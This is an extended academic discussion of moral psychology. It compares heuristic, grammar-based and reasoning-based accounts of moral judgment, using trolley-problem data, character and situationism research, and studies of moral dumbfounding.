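| Oscar turns the train toward the object | no | no | 72% |
| Ned turns the train toward the man | no | yes | 56% |
| Frank pushes the man | yes | yes | 11% |
| Push from the footbridge (Greene) | yes | yes | 31% |
| Trapdoor (Greene) | no | yes | 63% |
| Collision on the footbridge (Greene) | yes | no | 81% |

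A rule against personal force forbids the act wherever the second column has a "yes", and a rule against using people as a means forbids it wherever the third column does. In the internet study, the force rule agrees with the majority in all four cases, while the means rule disagrees with the majority about Ned. But the force rule doesn't explain why approval of Ned's act was 16 percentage points lower than approval of Oscar's, and it is badly wrong about the collision.

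A defender of one-cue rules could say that different people use different rules. Suppose 11% of people always approve of saving the five, 45% object only to personal force, 16% object only to using someone as a means, and 28% always object. Then 11% would approve of Frank's act, 56% of Ned's and 72% of Oscar's, as Hauser and colleagues found. This mixture is less accurate for Denise, since it predicts 72% for her too. Her case matches Oscar's on both cues, so no rule that uses only these two cues can explain the difference in approval.

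Greene's results are harder to explain in this way. If the samples that judged each case were alike, at least 32% of people would accept the trapdoor but not the push (63 − 31), and at least 50% would accept the collision but not the push (81 − 31). Only 69% rejected the push, so at least 13% of people would have to be in both groups. These people accept each feature separately and object only to the combination, which no one-cue rule can explain.

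Most people in the internet study could not give a justification that would account for their judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, found that whether people could do so depended on the distinction involved. When people explained their judgments of 32 scenarios, they often mentioned that an act is worse than an omission, or that physical contact makes harm worse. They seldom mentioned that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, although their judgments followed this pattern. This is evidence against the idea that people reason consciously from that principle, but not against Gigerenzer, who thinks that people can use heuristics unconsciously.

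### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgment to the ability to recognize a grammatical sentence, which people have even if they can't state the rules of grammar. In a 2005 commentary on Sunstein's article, he objected that Sunstein had a theory of moral mistakes but no theory of moral competence. Linguists work out what fluent speakers know before they try to explain slips of the tongue, and Mikhail thinks psychologists should study moral judgment in the same order.

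He proposes that people convert a story into a structured description before they judge it. In the footbridge case, the conversion would go roughly like this:

1. They put the events in order. Frank shoves the man, the man falls, the train hits him and stops, and the five survive.
2. They work out what causes what. The man's body stops the train, and stopping the train saves the five.
3. They separate what Frank intends from what he only foresees. Unless they hear otherwise, they assume that he is aiming at the good effect. Events that lead to it are his means, and events that branch off are side effects.
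4. They apply a deontic rule, which is a rule about what is forbidden, permitted or required. Shoving a man without his consent is battery, and killing him is homicide. According to the principle of double effect, such harm may be permissible if it is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and there is no better alternative.

Frank fails the last step because the battery and the killing are his means of saving the five, while Denise passes because the man's death is a side effect of turning the train.

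Mikhail draws these descriptions as tree diagrams and suggests a way to test them. People should accept the sentence "Denise killed the man by turning the train" but reject "Denise turned the train by killing the man". They should also accept that she threw the switch in order to turn the train, but not that she threw it in order to kill the man. These responses would show that they had understood the structure of the story, but not that they went through the four steps in that order or that the structure determined their moral judgment.

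Mikhail uses the same idea against an explanation based on emotion. In brain scans, Greene and colleagues found more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas the researchers classed as "personal". They concluded that emotion drives people's refusals in these dilemmas. Mikhail replied in *Any Animal Whatever* that 22 of the 25 personal stories describe what looks legally like purposeful battery, murder or both, and two others describe rape or sexual battery. People may therefore recognize a crime first and react emotionally afterwards. The overlap between personal stories and crimes weakens Greene's conclusion, but it doesn't establish whether the recognition or the emotion comes first.

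The comparison with grammar is weakest in Ned's case. Mikhail's rule forbids Ned to turn the train, but 56% of people approved of his turning it. Fluent speakers don't usually disagree this much about whether a simple sentence is grammatical. The means principle seems to influence people's judgments without determining them.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich doubted that using people as a means explains the difference at all. They gave 56 students four stories in which someone could reduce the number of victims. In one, a bomb threatens nine guests in a restaurant. Some students read that a person could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, and others that he could throw one guest onto the bomb. In all four stories, students tended to favor redirecting the threat and to oppose moving the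 victim.

The second experiment tested whether using people as a means affected moral judgments. A train was about to hit a bus with ten passengers, and 123 students rated whether an employee should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). The average rating was 4.85 when he could redirect the train toward a bus with two passengers, and 4.74 when the track looped back and the second bus was needed to stop the train. It fell to 3.73 when he had to push the second bus into the train's path. Ratings were therefore lower when he had to move the two passengers, while using them as a means had no detectable effect.

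Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that Hauser's loop result came partly from the wording. Ned's story first mentioned a heavy object on the track and then revealed that it was a man. This wording, which Oscar's story lacked, may have made people think more vividly about using the man to stop a train.

The researchers explain their results by what people attend to. When people think about redirecting a train, they compare its two possible paths, and therefore the two groups of victims. When they think about moving a person, they compare his fate with and without the move, and give less weight to everyone else. The researchers call this intervention myopia. In pilot tests, people who saw both versions noticed the similarity and carried their judgment over from one to the other.

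This explanation is closer to Gigerenzer's view than to Mikhail's, because it implies that people ignore some of the information. The rule "Redirect threats, but don't move victims" uses only one cue and agrees with the majority in all four of Hauser's cases. But it forbids opening the trapdoor, which most of Greene's participants accepted.

In 2016, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offered a more complex alternative called deontological coherence. They think people begin with rights and duties, then look for the judgment that fits best with these and with their beliefs about the facts and the people involved. As in Glöckner and Betsch's network, a judgment can also change the beliefs that led to it. Holyoak and Powell presented the framework as a way to unify findings that psychologists had explained with an assortment of heuristics and biases.

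A 2015 study by Horne, Powell and Hummel shows this kind of change. Participants strongly endorsed a principle of saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma in which almost everyone rejects saving the most lives. Their support for the principle fell and was still lower several hours later. We would expect this drop if people try to make their moral beliefs fit together, whereas a rule that responds to one cue gives no reason to expect it. But coherence theories are too flexible, like other network models.

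### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

A moral judgment can also depend on acts that nobody will perform. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked people about 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. The fish population can survive if fewer than three people use the hook, but it will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will.

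In the first version of the story, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the second, they would all like to use the hook but hold back to protect the lake. John's hook does no harm in either version, but 76% of people found his action acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

The imitate-your-peers heuristic can't explain this difference, since none of John's peers uses the hook in either version. A defender could say that the people who hold back reveal a social norm against it. In a further experiment, John's neighbors all wanted the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment, whether or not overuse could destroy the fish population. Yet 51% of people found John's action acceptable when it could, compared with 93% when it could not.

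Levine and colleagues explain these judgments by universalization, in which people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. They model the probability that a person finds an act acceptable as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is total welfare if they did, and U(0) is total welfare if nobody did. The number τ measures how much the difference between U(n) and U(0) matters to the person, and β is her general leaning against the act. If τ is 3 and β is −1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, when universal permission would do no harm, and 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, when it would reduce welfare by one unit.

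The model describes only some people. When 350 participants judged the same act six times, each with a different number of interested people, 55% always accepted it and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would be in danger. A much simpler rule could also produce the answers of the 73% who never changed theirs. The researchers had excluded another 350 people for failing questions about the story, so even the 27% may overstate how common this reasoning is.

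Levine and colleagues see universalization as one of several methods people use to make moral judgments, and they don't claim it is the main one. They acknowledge that this raises the strategy selection problem. Critics of the toolbox who adopt this view therefore have to solve that problem too.

### A short decision tree

The results show that one cue is not enough, but a heuristic can use several. A fast-and-frugal tree asks a few questions in order, and any of them can end the process. For trolley cases, it might go like this:

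1. Does the act save more people than it kills? If not, forbid it.
2. Would the plan still work if the victim were not there? If so, permit it.
3. Does the person use his own force on the victim? If so, forbid it. Otherwise, permit it.

The tree permits what Denise, Oscar and Ned do, as well as the trapdoor and the collision, and it forbids the push. It therefore matches the majority judgment in all seven rows of the table. But anyone can draw such a tree after seeing the results, so its advocates would have to test it on new cases. The tree also doesn't explain why approval is so much lower for Ned than for Oscar.

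Still, the tree is a good answer to the inference from premise 3 to premise 5, because people can distinguish these cases by asking three questions, with no weighing beyond a count of lives. Cushman and colleagues allow for this answer, because they call any single factor that consistently changes people's judgments a "principle" and make no assumption about the mental process behind it.

The tree's second question is harder to answer than it looks. Someone using take-the-best only has to know whether a city has a football team. To tell whether Ned's plan would work without the man, someone using the tree has to imagine the scene without him and follow the train around the loop. She must already have worked out the causal structure, which is the second of Mikhail's steps. The dispute is therefore partly about how much computation a cue requires.

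Gigerenzer could reply that heuristics often rely on complex abilities, as the recognition heuristic relies on memory. This is reasonable, but it means the heuristic explains less. If judging an act is mostly a matter of understanding who is causing what, and why, the heuristic describes only how people get from that understanding to a verdict.

Researchers could test whether even this last step is frugal by hiding the details of a story behind boxes that people open one at a time. Someone who follows the tree should stop opening boxes once she learns that more people will live and that the plan doesn't depend on the victim, while someone who checks everything before judging would also check how the victim dies.

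In 2013, the legal scholar Mark Kelman compared the dispute between Sunstein and Mikhail to the one between the heuristics-and-biases program and the fast-and-frugal school. He placed Mikhail on the fast-and-frugal side because, in Mikhail's theory, people judge without reflection by processing a few critical features of the situation. Kelman also thinks Mikhail's work shares many of that school's problems.

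Kelman is right that only a few features enter Mikhail's final rule. But people may need a lot of information to identify those features, and double effect also requires them to compare the good with the harm. His argument also doesn't show that Gigerenzer's own four rules can explain these judgments. Imitation, equal division and tit-for-tat don't apply to Denise, who has no peers to copy, nothing to divide and no partner to repay. If letting the train run counts as the default, the remaining rule requires her to do nothing, but 89% of people think she may act.

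### Certainty, and judging instead of acting

Gigerenzer makes a different objection, that trolley cases are artificially certain. The stories list every option and its exact result, so they turn a large world, where some of these are unknown, into a small one. On a real bridge, Frank could not be sure that the man's body would stop the train.

Doubt of this kind could affect people's answers only if it were considerable. If pushing the man is certain to kill him and saves the five with probability p, it saves a net 5p − 1 lives on average, which is positive whenever p is above 20%. Greene and colleagues tried to take account of what participants thought would really happen and still found an effect of personal force. Doubt more plausibly explains the smaller difference between Ned and Oscar, since a heavy object seems more likely than a man to stop a train.

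Hauser and colleagues defend artificial cases, arguing that researchers can change one feature at a time and that participants have no personal attachment to the details. Mikhail adds that linguists learn about grammar from nonsense sentences that nobody would say. These are good reasons to use trolley cases to discover which distinctions people can draw, but they don't show how much people rely on those distinctions when the facts are unclear and there is little time.

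A person's judgment may also differ from what she would do. Hauser and colleagues say that they studied judgment, not behavior. In a 2018 experiment, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that the participants could redirect it to a single mouse. Participants didn't know the shock was fake. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as people who faced it. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

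This gap between judgment and conduct protects much of Gigerenzer's theory, because his main examples are about conduct. The cases of Frank and Denise don't undermine his claim that people keep the default on organ donation. But Gigerenzer has also applied heuristics to moral intuition, in his 2008 chapter and again in 2023, so he can't treat judgments as irrelevant. Some judgments are also actions. A juror who chooses between murder and manslaughter has to consider what the defendant intended, and her verdict can decide how long he spends in prison. Mikhail's own example is the law of armed conflict, which forbids armies to target civilians but sometimes allows attacks that will foreseeably kill some of them.

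### Universality and innateness

Mikhail's critics doubt that the moral grammar is universal or innate. The internet study reached people in 120 countries, but all of them answered in English and most came from English-speaking nations. Within that sample, the pattern hardly varied with age, sex, education or religion. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported much broader evidence from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch case, less often in the loop case and least often in the footbridge case. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

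The shared order is good evidence that people everywhere respond to some of the same features, but they need not be born with a moral grammar to do so. Children in every society could learn to distinguish what someone meant to do from what merely happened, because adults react so differently to the two.

Studies of children have not settled this. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In the first story they heard, children were less likely to approve if all the other children wanted a rock too. But of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer each time. Only 26 changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 did the opposite. Even the youngest children had also had four years to learn.

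In *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, the philosopher Florian Demont argues that Mikhail has not shown how the unconscious processes he describes produce an "ought". A person could classify Frank's push as battery, as a law student might in an exam, without thinking that Frank ought not to do it. The decision tree has the same problem, because a person could notice that Frank used his own force without objecting to it.

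## Stable differences between people

Some people give to charity, return favors and help strangers more reliably than others do. Gigerenzer accepts this, but he doubts that such differences explain his main examples. On organ donation, he writes that "character is unlikely to explain the big picture", meaning the gap between countries such as Germany and Austria. He is probably right about that gap, but character may still explain a good deal about which Germans sign up.

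### Two firms with different defaults

Suppose two firms hire similar people and differ only in how they handle monthly deductions for charity. At the first firm, employees give unless they opt out, and 90% give. At the second, employees give only if they opt in, and 20% do. The default explains the gap of 70 percentage points between the firms, but it can't explain why 10% opted out at the first or why 20% opted in at the second, because everyone at the same firm faced the same default.

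Statisticians can divide the variation in who gives into differences between the firms and differences within them. Overall, 55% of employees give, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Each firm is 35 points from the overall average, so the default accounts for 0.35², or about 0.12, which is about half of the total. The other half is differences between colleagues, and traits might explain some of it. If both firms had the same default, the default would explain none of the variation, even though it would influence each employee as much as before.

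The default also affects how much an employee's choice reveals about her. Suppose 20% of people would give under either default, 10% would give under neither, and 70% keep whatever default they find. Every donor at the second firm then chose to give, but only 20 of every 90 donors at the first firm (22%) would have signed up without the default. A colleague who wants to know who is generous therefore learns more from the donors at the second firm and from the people who opted out at the first.

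### The Good Samaritan study

Situationists hold that a person's situation usually explains her conduct much better than her character does. The philosopher John Doris defended a version of this view in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, which Gigerenzer cites with approval. One of the best-known pieces of evidence for this view is the Good Samaritan study, in which 10% of hurried theology students helped a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 63% of unhurried ones.

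Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, reported on 40 students. One of the ten hurried students helped (10%), as did five of the eight unhurried students (63%). The other 22 heard only that the assistant was ready for them, and ten of these (45%) helped. With groups this small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 45% for hurried students and from 24 to 91% for unhurried ones. The difference between these two groups is statistically significant, but the estimate of 53 percentage points is imprecise.

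About half of the students were on their way to give a short talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a wounded stranger whom two religious men have passed by. The others were going to talk about careers for seminary students. Of the 19 assigned the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the other 21. The difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson wrote of a "lack of effect". But a study this small can't show that there was no effect, because its results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in helping to an increase of more than 50 percentage points. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged the no-effect conclusion in 1975. Even so, *Who helps the samaritan?*, an article about a later experiment with Bible verses, cites Darley and Batson's study as evidence that religious thoughts don't make people more helpful.

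The study is also a weak test of character. Darley and Batson used questionnaires to measure religiousness as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a search for meaning. None of these predicted who would help. But the researchers didn't measure compassion or honesty, and with 40 people they had only about one chance in four of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of the traits that do predict generosity. (A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they go together perfectly.) The correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, so hurry accounted for about 14% of the variation in who helped. Much of the rest may be due to chance, but differences between students could also explain a large part of it.

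Each student also met the man only once, so the study can't show that any student was inconsistent. If the groups were alike, about half of the students would have helped when unhurried but not when hurried, which is strong evidence that hurry matters. It doesn't show that compassion is unstable, because the most compassionate students might have been the most likely to help in both conditions, even if hurry made everyone less likely to help.

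Darley and Batson did not conclude that the hurried students were callous. Some students said they hadn't recognized the scene as calling for an ethical decision. Others seemed anxious afterwards, and the researchers thought they had been torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter who was relying on them. Batson and other colleagues tested this idea in a follow-up published in 1978. Hurry again reduced helping, but mainly among students who believed their participation was important to the experimenter. Someone who hurries past for that reason may be acting on one good trait instead of another.

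Darley and Batson did find a possible role for personality in how students helped. Some of the 16 helpers insisted on staying with the man or taking him for coffee, even after he said he was all right. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this, and those who saw religion as a search for meaning were less likely. The researchers suggested that people decide whether to help in an instant, which leaves little time for personality to have an effect, while deciding how to help takes longer. However, they reached this explanation after looking at the data, and 16 people are too few to establish it.

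### Consistency across games and over time

To find out whether people are consistent, researchers have to observe the same people more than once. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand did this in 2014 with more than 1,400 people, who played several games in which they could give up money to benefit others. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the others, and their choices correlated with those they made in the same games about four months later. Generous players were also more helpful outside the games, for example in a tedious task that benefited the researchers. Peysakhovich and his colleagues called this pattern a "cooperative phenotype". Willingness to punish selfish behavior was not part of the pattern and seems to be a separate tendency.

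*Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) reports similar results from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. They also tended to trust strangers and to make deontological judgments in moral dilemmas.

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) cites research in which people's choices correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 when they played the same game twice and at about 0.40 between different games. Since everyone played the same game, the higher correlation rules out the idea that choices depend only on the situation. The correlation between different games suggests a general tendency to be generous, but it is too low for someone's choice in one game to be a good guide to her choice in another.

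Gigerenzer can reasonably reply that most of these games put people in much the same environment, dividing money with strangers. The games usually offer no default to keep and no friends to copy, so two of his four heuristics hardly apply. People might be consistent across such games and still change their behavior completely when a default changes. It is also unclear how well the games represent daily life. Some researchers have found that people who are generous in games help more elsewhere, but Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez found in 2019 that choices in games were poor predictors of social behavior in the field.

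### Which traits matter in which games

In *Personality and prosocial behavior*, Thielmann and colleagues combined 770 studies to find out which of 51 personality traits predict generous or cooperative choices. Most traits had small correlations with these choices, and many had none. The correlation was about zero for extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism, 0.12 for agreeableness and 0.07 for openness to experience. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies with the same title, Kline and colleagues (2019) also found that only agreeableness and openness, of these five traits, predicted such choices.

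Honesty-Humility was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.20. People who score high on this trait tend to be sincere, modest and fair, and tend not to exploit others even when they could get away with it. If half of all people are generous in some game, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 60% of people in the top half for Honesty-Humility are generous, compared with 40% in the bottom half. Social value orientation, which is how much a person cares about someone else's payoff, had the highest correlation, at 0.26. But researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide imaginary sums of money, so the correlation is partly between one game and another.

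Results vary widely between games around the average of 0.20. Thielmann and colleagues expected this, because a trait can only show when a situation gives people an opportunity to act on it, which they call an affordance. Honesty-Humility should matter most when a player can take advantage of someone who can't respond, and not at all when the player can't exploit anyone. The games include the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return.

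| Player's position | Opportunity to exploit the other player | Correlation with Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Divides money with someone who must accept it | clear | 0.26 |
| Decides how much to return in the trust game | clear | 0.22 |
| Contributes to a shared benefit, or cooperates, in a social dilemma | clear | 0.18 |
| Decides how much to send in the trust game | limited | 0.11 |
| Makes an offer in the ultimatum game, which the other can reject | limited | 0.09 |
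| Accepts or rejects an offer in the ultimatum game | none | 0.02 |

The type of game explained 71% of the between-study variation in these correlations. This supports Gigerenzer's formula that behavior is a function of mind and environment, and makes it more precise. A selfish person and a fair person may make the same offer if the other player can reject low offers, but they will tend to act differently if she can't.

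The approach was less successful for traits related to returning favors and forgiving wrongs. Thielmann and colleagues predicted that forgiveness would matter most when people were responding to what another player had done, but its correlations did not follow this pattern. Researchers therefore can't yet predict from a game's rules which traits will matter in it, except for traits related to exploitation.

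### Single acts and averages

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were honest on one test were only slightly more likely to be honest on another; the average correlation was roughly 0.23. Situationists have long cited correlations of this size as evidence against stable character traits.

A single act is a poor measure of a lasting tendency because many other things also affect the act. Suppose one woman helps on 60% of occasions and another on 40%. If someone watches each of them once, there is a 36% chance that only the first helps (0.6 × 0.6), a 16% chance that only the second does (0.4 × 0.4), which would mislead the observer, and a 48% chance that they act alike, which would not show who is more helpful. Over 25 occasions each, the first woman has about a 90% chance of helping more often than the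 second.

If any two single acts have a correlation of r, the correlation between two averages of k acts each is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.23, the averages of two sets of nine tests would correlate at about 0.73. Hartshorne and May's children could therefore differ considerably in overall honesty, even though a child's result on one test only weakly predicted their result on another.

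Averaging behavior over several games does less to help a questionnaire predict it. If Honesty-Humility correlates at 0.20 with generosity in each game, and generosity in any two games correlates at 0.40, then the correlation between Honesty-Humility and average generosity over four games should be about 0.27. It would never rise above 0.32, however many games people played.

People can also have stable averages even if each of their acts depends heavily on the situation. Averages are useful to an employer who wants to know which applicant will be honest over several years. Situationists, however, ask what a person will do on a particular occasion. Whether a passer-by is late may predict whether she helps a man slumped in a doorway better than her usual behavior does.

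### Stable differences in the use of heuristics

Defenders of the toolbox can accept that people differ in stable ways. People may tend to use different heuristics, or they may use the same heuristic with different settings. For example, one person who plays tit-for-tat may retaliate after a single hostile act, and another only after two in a row.

In *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer rejected a defense of the idea of a cautious character, which holds that cautious people choose a cautious heuristic. If that were so, they argued, cautious people should always pick the gamble with the best worst outcome, and bold people the one with the biggest prize. They cited evidence that people's choices fit the priority heuristic better than either of these rules.

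This argument doesn't rule out differences in a heuristic's settings, such as its thresholds. Someone who follows the priority heuristic prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $5, because she ignores differences between minimum payoffs that are smaller than a tenth of the biggest prize. If her threshold were a twentieth, the $5 difference would be large enough to count, and she would take the sure money. People with different thresholds would differ in how cautious they seem, though they would all follow the same steps.

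Such differences bring the theory closer to the view it was meant to replace. A lasting tendency to use the equality heuristic helps predict what a person will do, and most psychologists would call it a trait. It would still be a different trait from generosity. Someone who likes to split things equally should divide a windfall evenly with a stranger and also tend to divide her savings evenly among investment funds. A generous person who does not use the heuristic would share the windfall but would have no reason to split her savings evenly.

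Gigerenzer left open whether the same people keep defaults in moral and nonmoral matters. To find out, researchers could give each person 20 real choices, ten moral and ten nonmoral, and toss a coin to set the default in each. The coin toss is needed because people may keep a default simply because they prefer it, as when someone stays registered as an organ donor because she wants to be one. Someone who always keeps the default will choose the generous option only when the coin makes it the default, while someone who always acts on her own preferences will choose the default about half the time.

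If people who keep most moral defaults also keep most non-moral ones, that would support the idea of a general default heuristic that some people use more than others. Researchers would still have to check that these people were not merely inattentive. Without such a correlation, people could still use the same rule in both domains, but knowing that someone keeps defaults when buying insurance would not help predict her moral behavior.

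### Results that would count against the theory

The formula that moral behavior is a function of mind and environment is compatible with any discovery about personality, because traits are part of the mind. Gigerenzer's more specific claim that the environment explains the large differences could turn out to be false.

Researchers could test the environment-centered account by having the two firms give each new employee a personality questionnaire and then assign the employee a default at random. The account passes if about 90% give under one default and 20% under the other, even if Honesty-Humility predicts who departs from the default. It fails for these firms if the rates are, for example, 60% and 50%, and the questionnaire predicts well who gives under both defaults. The default would then account for only about 1% of the variation in giving, compared with 4% for a trait with a correlation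 of 0.20.

A single result of this kind would count only against the default heuristic in that setting. To challenge the account more generally, researchers would need to find the same result with other features of the environment that Gigerenzer considers important, such as what most of a person's peers do. They would have to choose those features, and how much to vary them, before seeing the results. Otherwise a defender could say that the experiment had changed the wrong feature, and a critic could pick changes too small to affect behavior.

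## Whether heuristic explanations leave room for reasons and agency

Suppose the two firms get the result Gigerenzer expects, and most employees give to charity only if giving is the default. Clara works at the firm where it is. She gives, and says she does so to help poor children, but at the other firm she would have given nothing. A critic could argue that on Gigerenzer's account she deserves little credit:

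1. Clara's environment triggered a heuristic, which produced her donation.
2. The reasons she states for the donation did not produce it.
3. An act that a person's reasons did not produce is not an exercise of moral agency.
4. So her donation was not an exercise of moral agency.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. A fire alarm triggers people to leave a building, but they still leave for a reason, which is that there may be a fire. Clara may likewise have taken the default as a sign that her employer had found a good charity. There is also a gap between premise 2, about the reasons she states, and premise 3, about the reasons she has. If she gave because she trusted her employer's choice, she acted for a reason but named a different one.

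### What Gigerenzer accepts

Gigerenzer accepts premise 1 for much of moral behavior and comes close to accepting premise 2. In his 2010 essay, he writes that people are often unaware of the heuristics and surroundings that guide their moral behavior, so researchers can't rely on self-reports alone. He thinks this could explain why the teenagers who had vowed to abstain from sex used less contraception. If they copied their friends without realizing it, they would not have prepared for breaking the vow.

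But a heuristic doesn't have to be unconscious. Gigerenzer and Arie Kruglanski argued in 2011 that the same heuristic can underlie both intuitive and deliberate judgments (discussed in Nadurak 2022, *Moral Heuristics and Two Types of Information Processing*). Someone who knows little about charities may decide to copy a well-informed friend, and can truthfully give this as the reason for her choice. Premise 2 is false of her, even though she used a heuristic.

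Gigerenzer leaves room for agency by treating morally responsible action as the ability to choose a proper heuristic. On this view, Clara's agency would lie more in how she came to rely on the default than in the donation itself. This helps only if she has some control over the choice. Gigerenzer says that people select heuristics consciously or unconsciously, and if her surroundings also triggered the selection, the critic can make the same argument about it. "Proper" also needs explaining, because a swindler may be good at choosing heuristics that suit his purposes.

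### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence for premise 2 is Haidt's research on moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral judgment even though they can't support it with reasons. Stanley et al. (2019) describe this research as some of the most often cited evidence against the view that reasoning produces moral judgments.

In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about 30 American students on a story in which Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer challenged the students' reasons, for example by pointing out that nobody was harmed. By the end, 32% said it was OK, while many of the others said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion had produced their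 judgment and that they had looked for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but gave up defending them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These 24 found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

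In a second study, they interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told them it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of those who heard this changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

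The third study tried to measure how many people are truly dumbfounded. Over a semester, 53 students completed three surveys, and 68% of them disapproved of what the siblings did. Only 14 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 disapproved. In interviews, one of the four changed her judgment, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53, or about 2%.

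This figure is too low to be a fair estimate. The other 39 students held a belief that could support disapproval, so they could not count as dumbfounded even if revulsion had produced their judgment. Among the 14 who could count as dumbfounded, the rate was 7% after the interviews and up to 29% before them. McHugh, McGann and colleagues add in *Reasons or rationalizations* that the interviews pressured students to be consistent.

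A central objection is that people can agree with a reason without having acted on it. In one example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat agrees that this is another reason not to go, even though it isn't why he said no.

In their largest study, 502 people read the story online, followed by arguments against condemning the siblings. They then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The researchers counted the second answer as dumbfounded, and compared several rules for excluding people who might have had a reason:

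| Who was excluded | People left | Dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason (Royzman and colleagues' rule) | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only those who had also stated that reason unprompted | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As above, but an appeal to harm counted only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 (20%) |

Royzman and colleagues' rule also excluded 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did. These 66 had endorsed a reason for condemning the siblings but didn't condemn them, which is good evidence that endorsing a reason doesn't show what someone's judgment depends on. The rule in the last row is less convincing. It counted people as consistent only if they also condemned boxing and contact sports, but someone can worry about harm to the siblings and still think rugby is worth the risk.

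It is also unclear what people mean when they say they can't think of a reason. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the same three options to 181 Indian participants. Of these, 18% chose the dumbfounded answer for the siblings and 26% chose it for the push in the footbridge case. The second group knew that the push killed someone, an obvious reason to think it wrong. Many of them may have meant only that they couldn't answer the argument for pushing him.

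Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but most people in these studies did not show it, and some of those who did may have had reasons they failed to express. It is also evidence about how people judge others, and none of Gigerenzer's four rules applies to Julie and Mark. The light-bulb experiment is more relevant to defaults. The default may have prompted the reasons people thought of, but those reasons still seem to have influenced the choice.

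### Reasoning that people don't notice

May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, argues that people often reason without being aware of it. Film viewers who see two people sitting in separate rooms of the same home, both looking sad and angry, may infer that they are a couple who just had a fight. Few viewers go through the steps consciously. May thinks moral judgments often work this way, because they vary with how much harm someone caused, whether they meant to, and whether they acted or merely let it happen. If he is right, people who can't state their reasons may still have judged on the basis of them.

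May also argues that emotions have less influence than Haidt's explanation requires. In one experiment, people who smelled something foul judged incest more harshly, but meta-analyses suggest that such effects are tiny or nonexistent. Feelings often follow from beliefs about what happened. For example, people feel sorry for a student who missed classes because of a car accident, but have little sympathy for one who went away with friends.

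In a commentary on May's book, Kauppinen, in *What Is Sentimentalism?*, makes three main objections:

- May counts too much as inference. People can recognize a sofa as furniture without reasoning from premises, and they may recognize a wrong act in the same way. Even if their judgments fit a principle, they need not have reasoned from it.
- The evidence shows that people draw inferences about facts, such as what someone intended. David Hume, who thought that morality rests on sentiment, accepted this. He held that feeling takes people from the facts to a moral verdict, and May hasn't shown that reasoning does so instead.
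- Reasoning has to start somewhere. From "lying is wrong" and "he lied" it follows that he did something wrong, but May doesn't explain how people reason their way to the principle that lying is wrong.

In *Defending optimistic rationalism* (2019), his reply to commentators, May elaborates on what he means by moral reasoning and argues that his view can also explain what supposedly only sentiment-based theories could explain.

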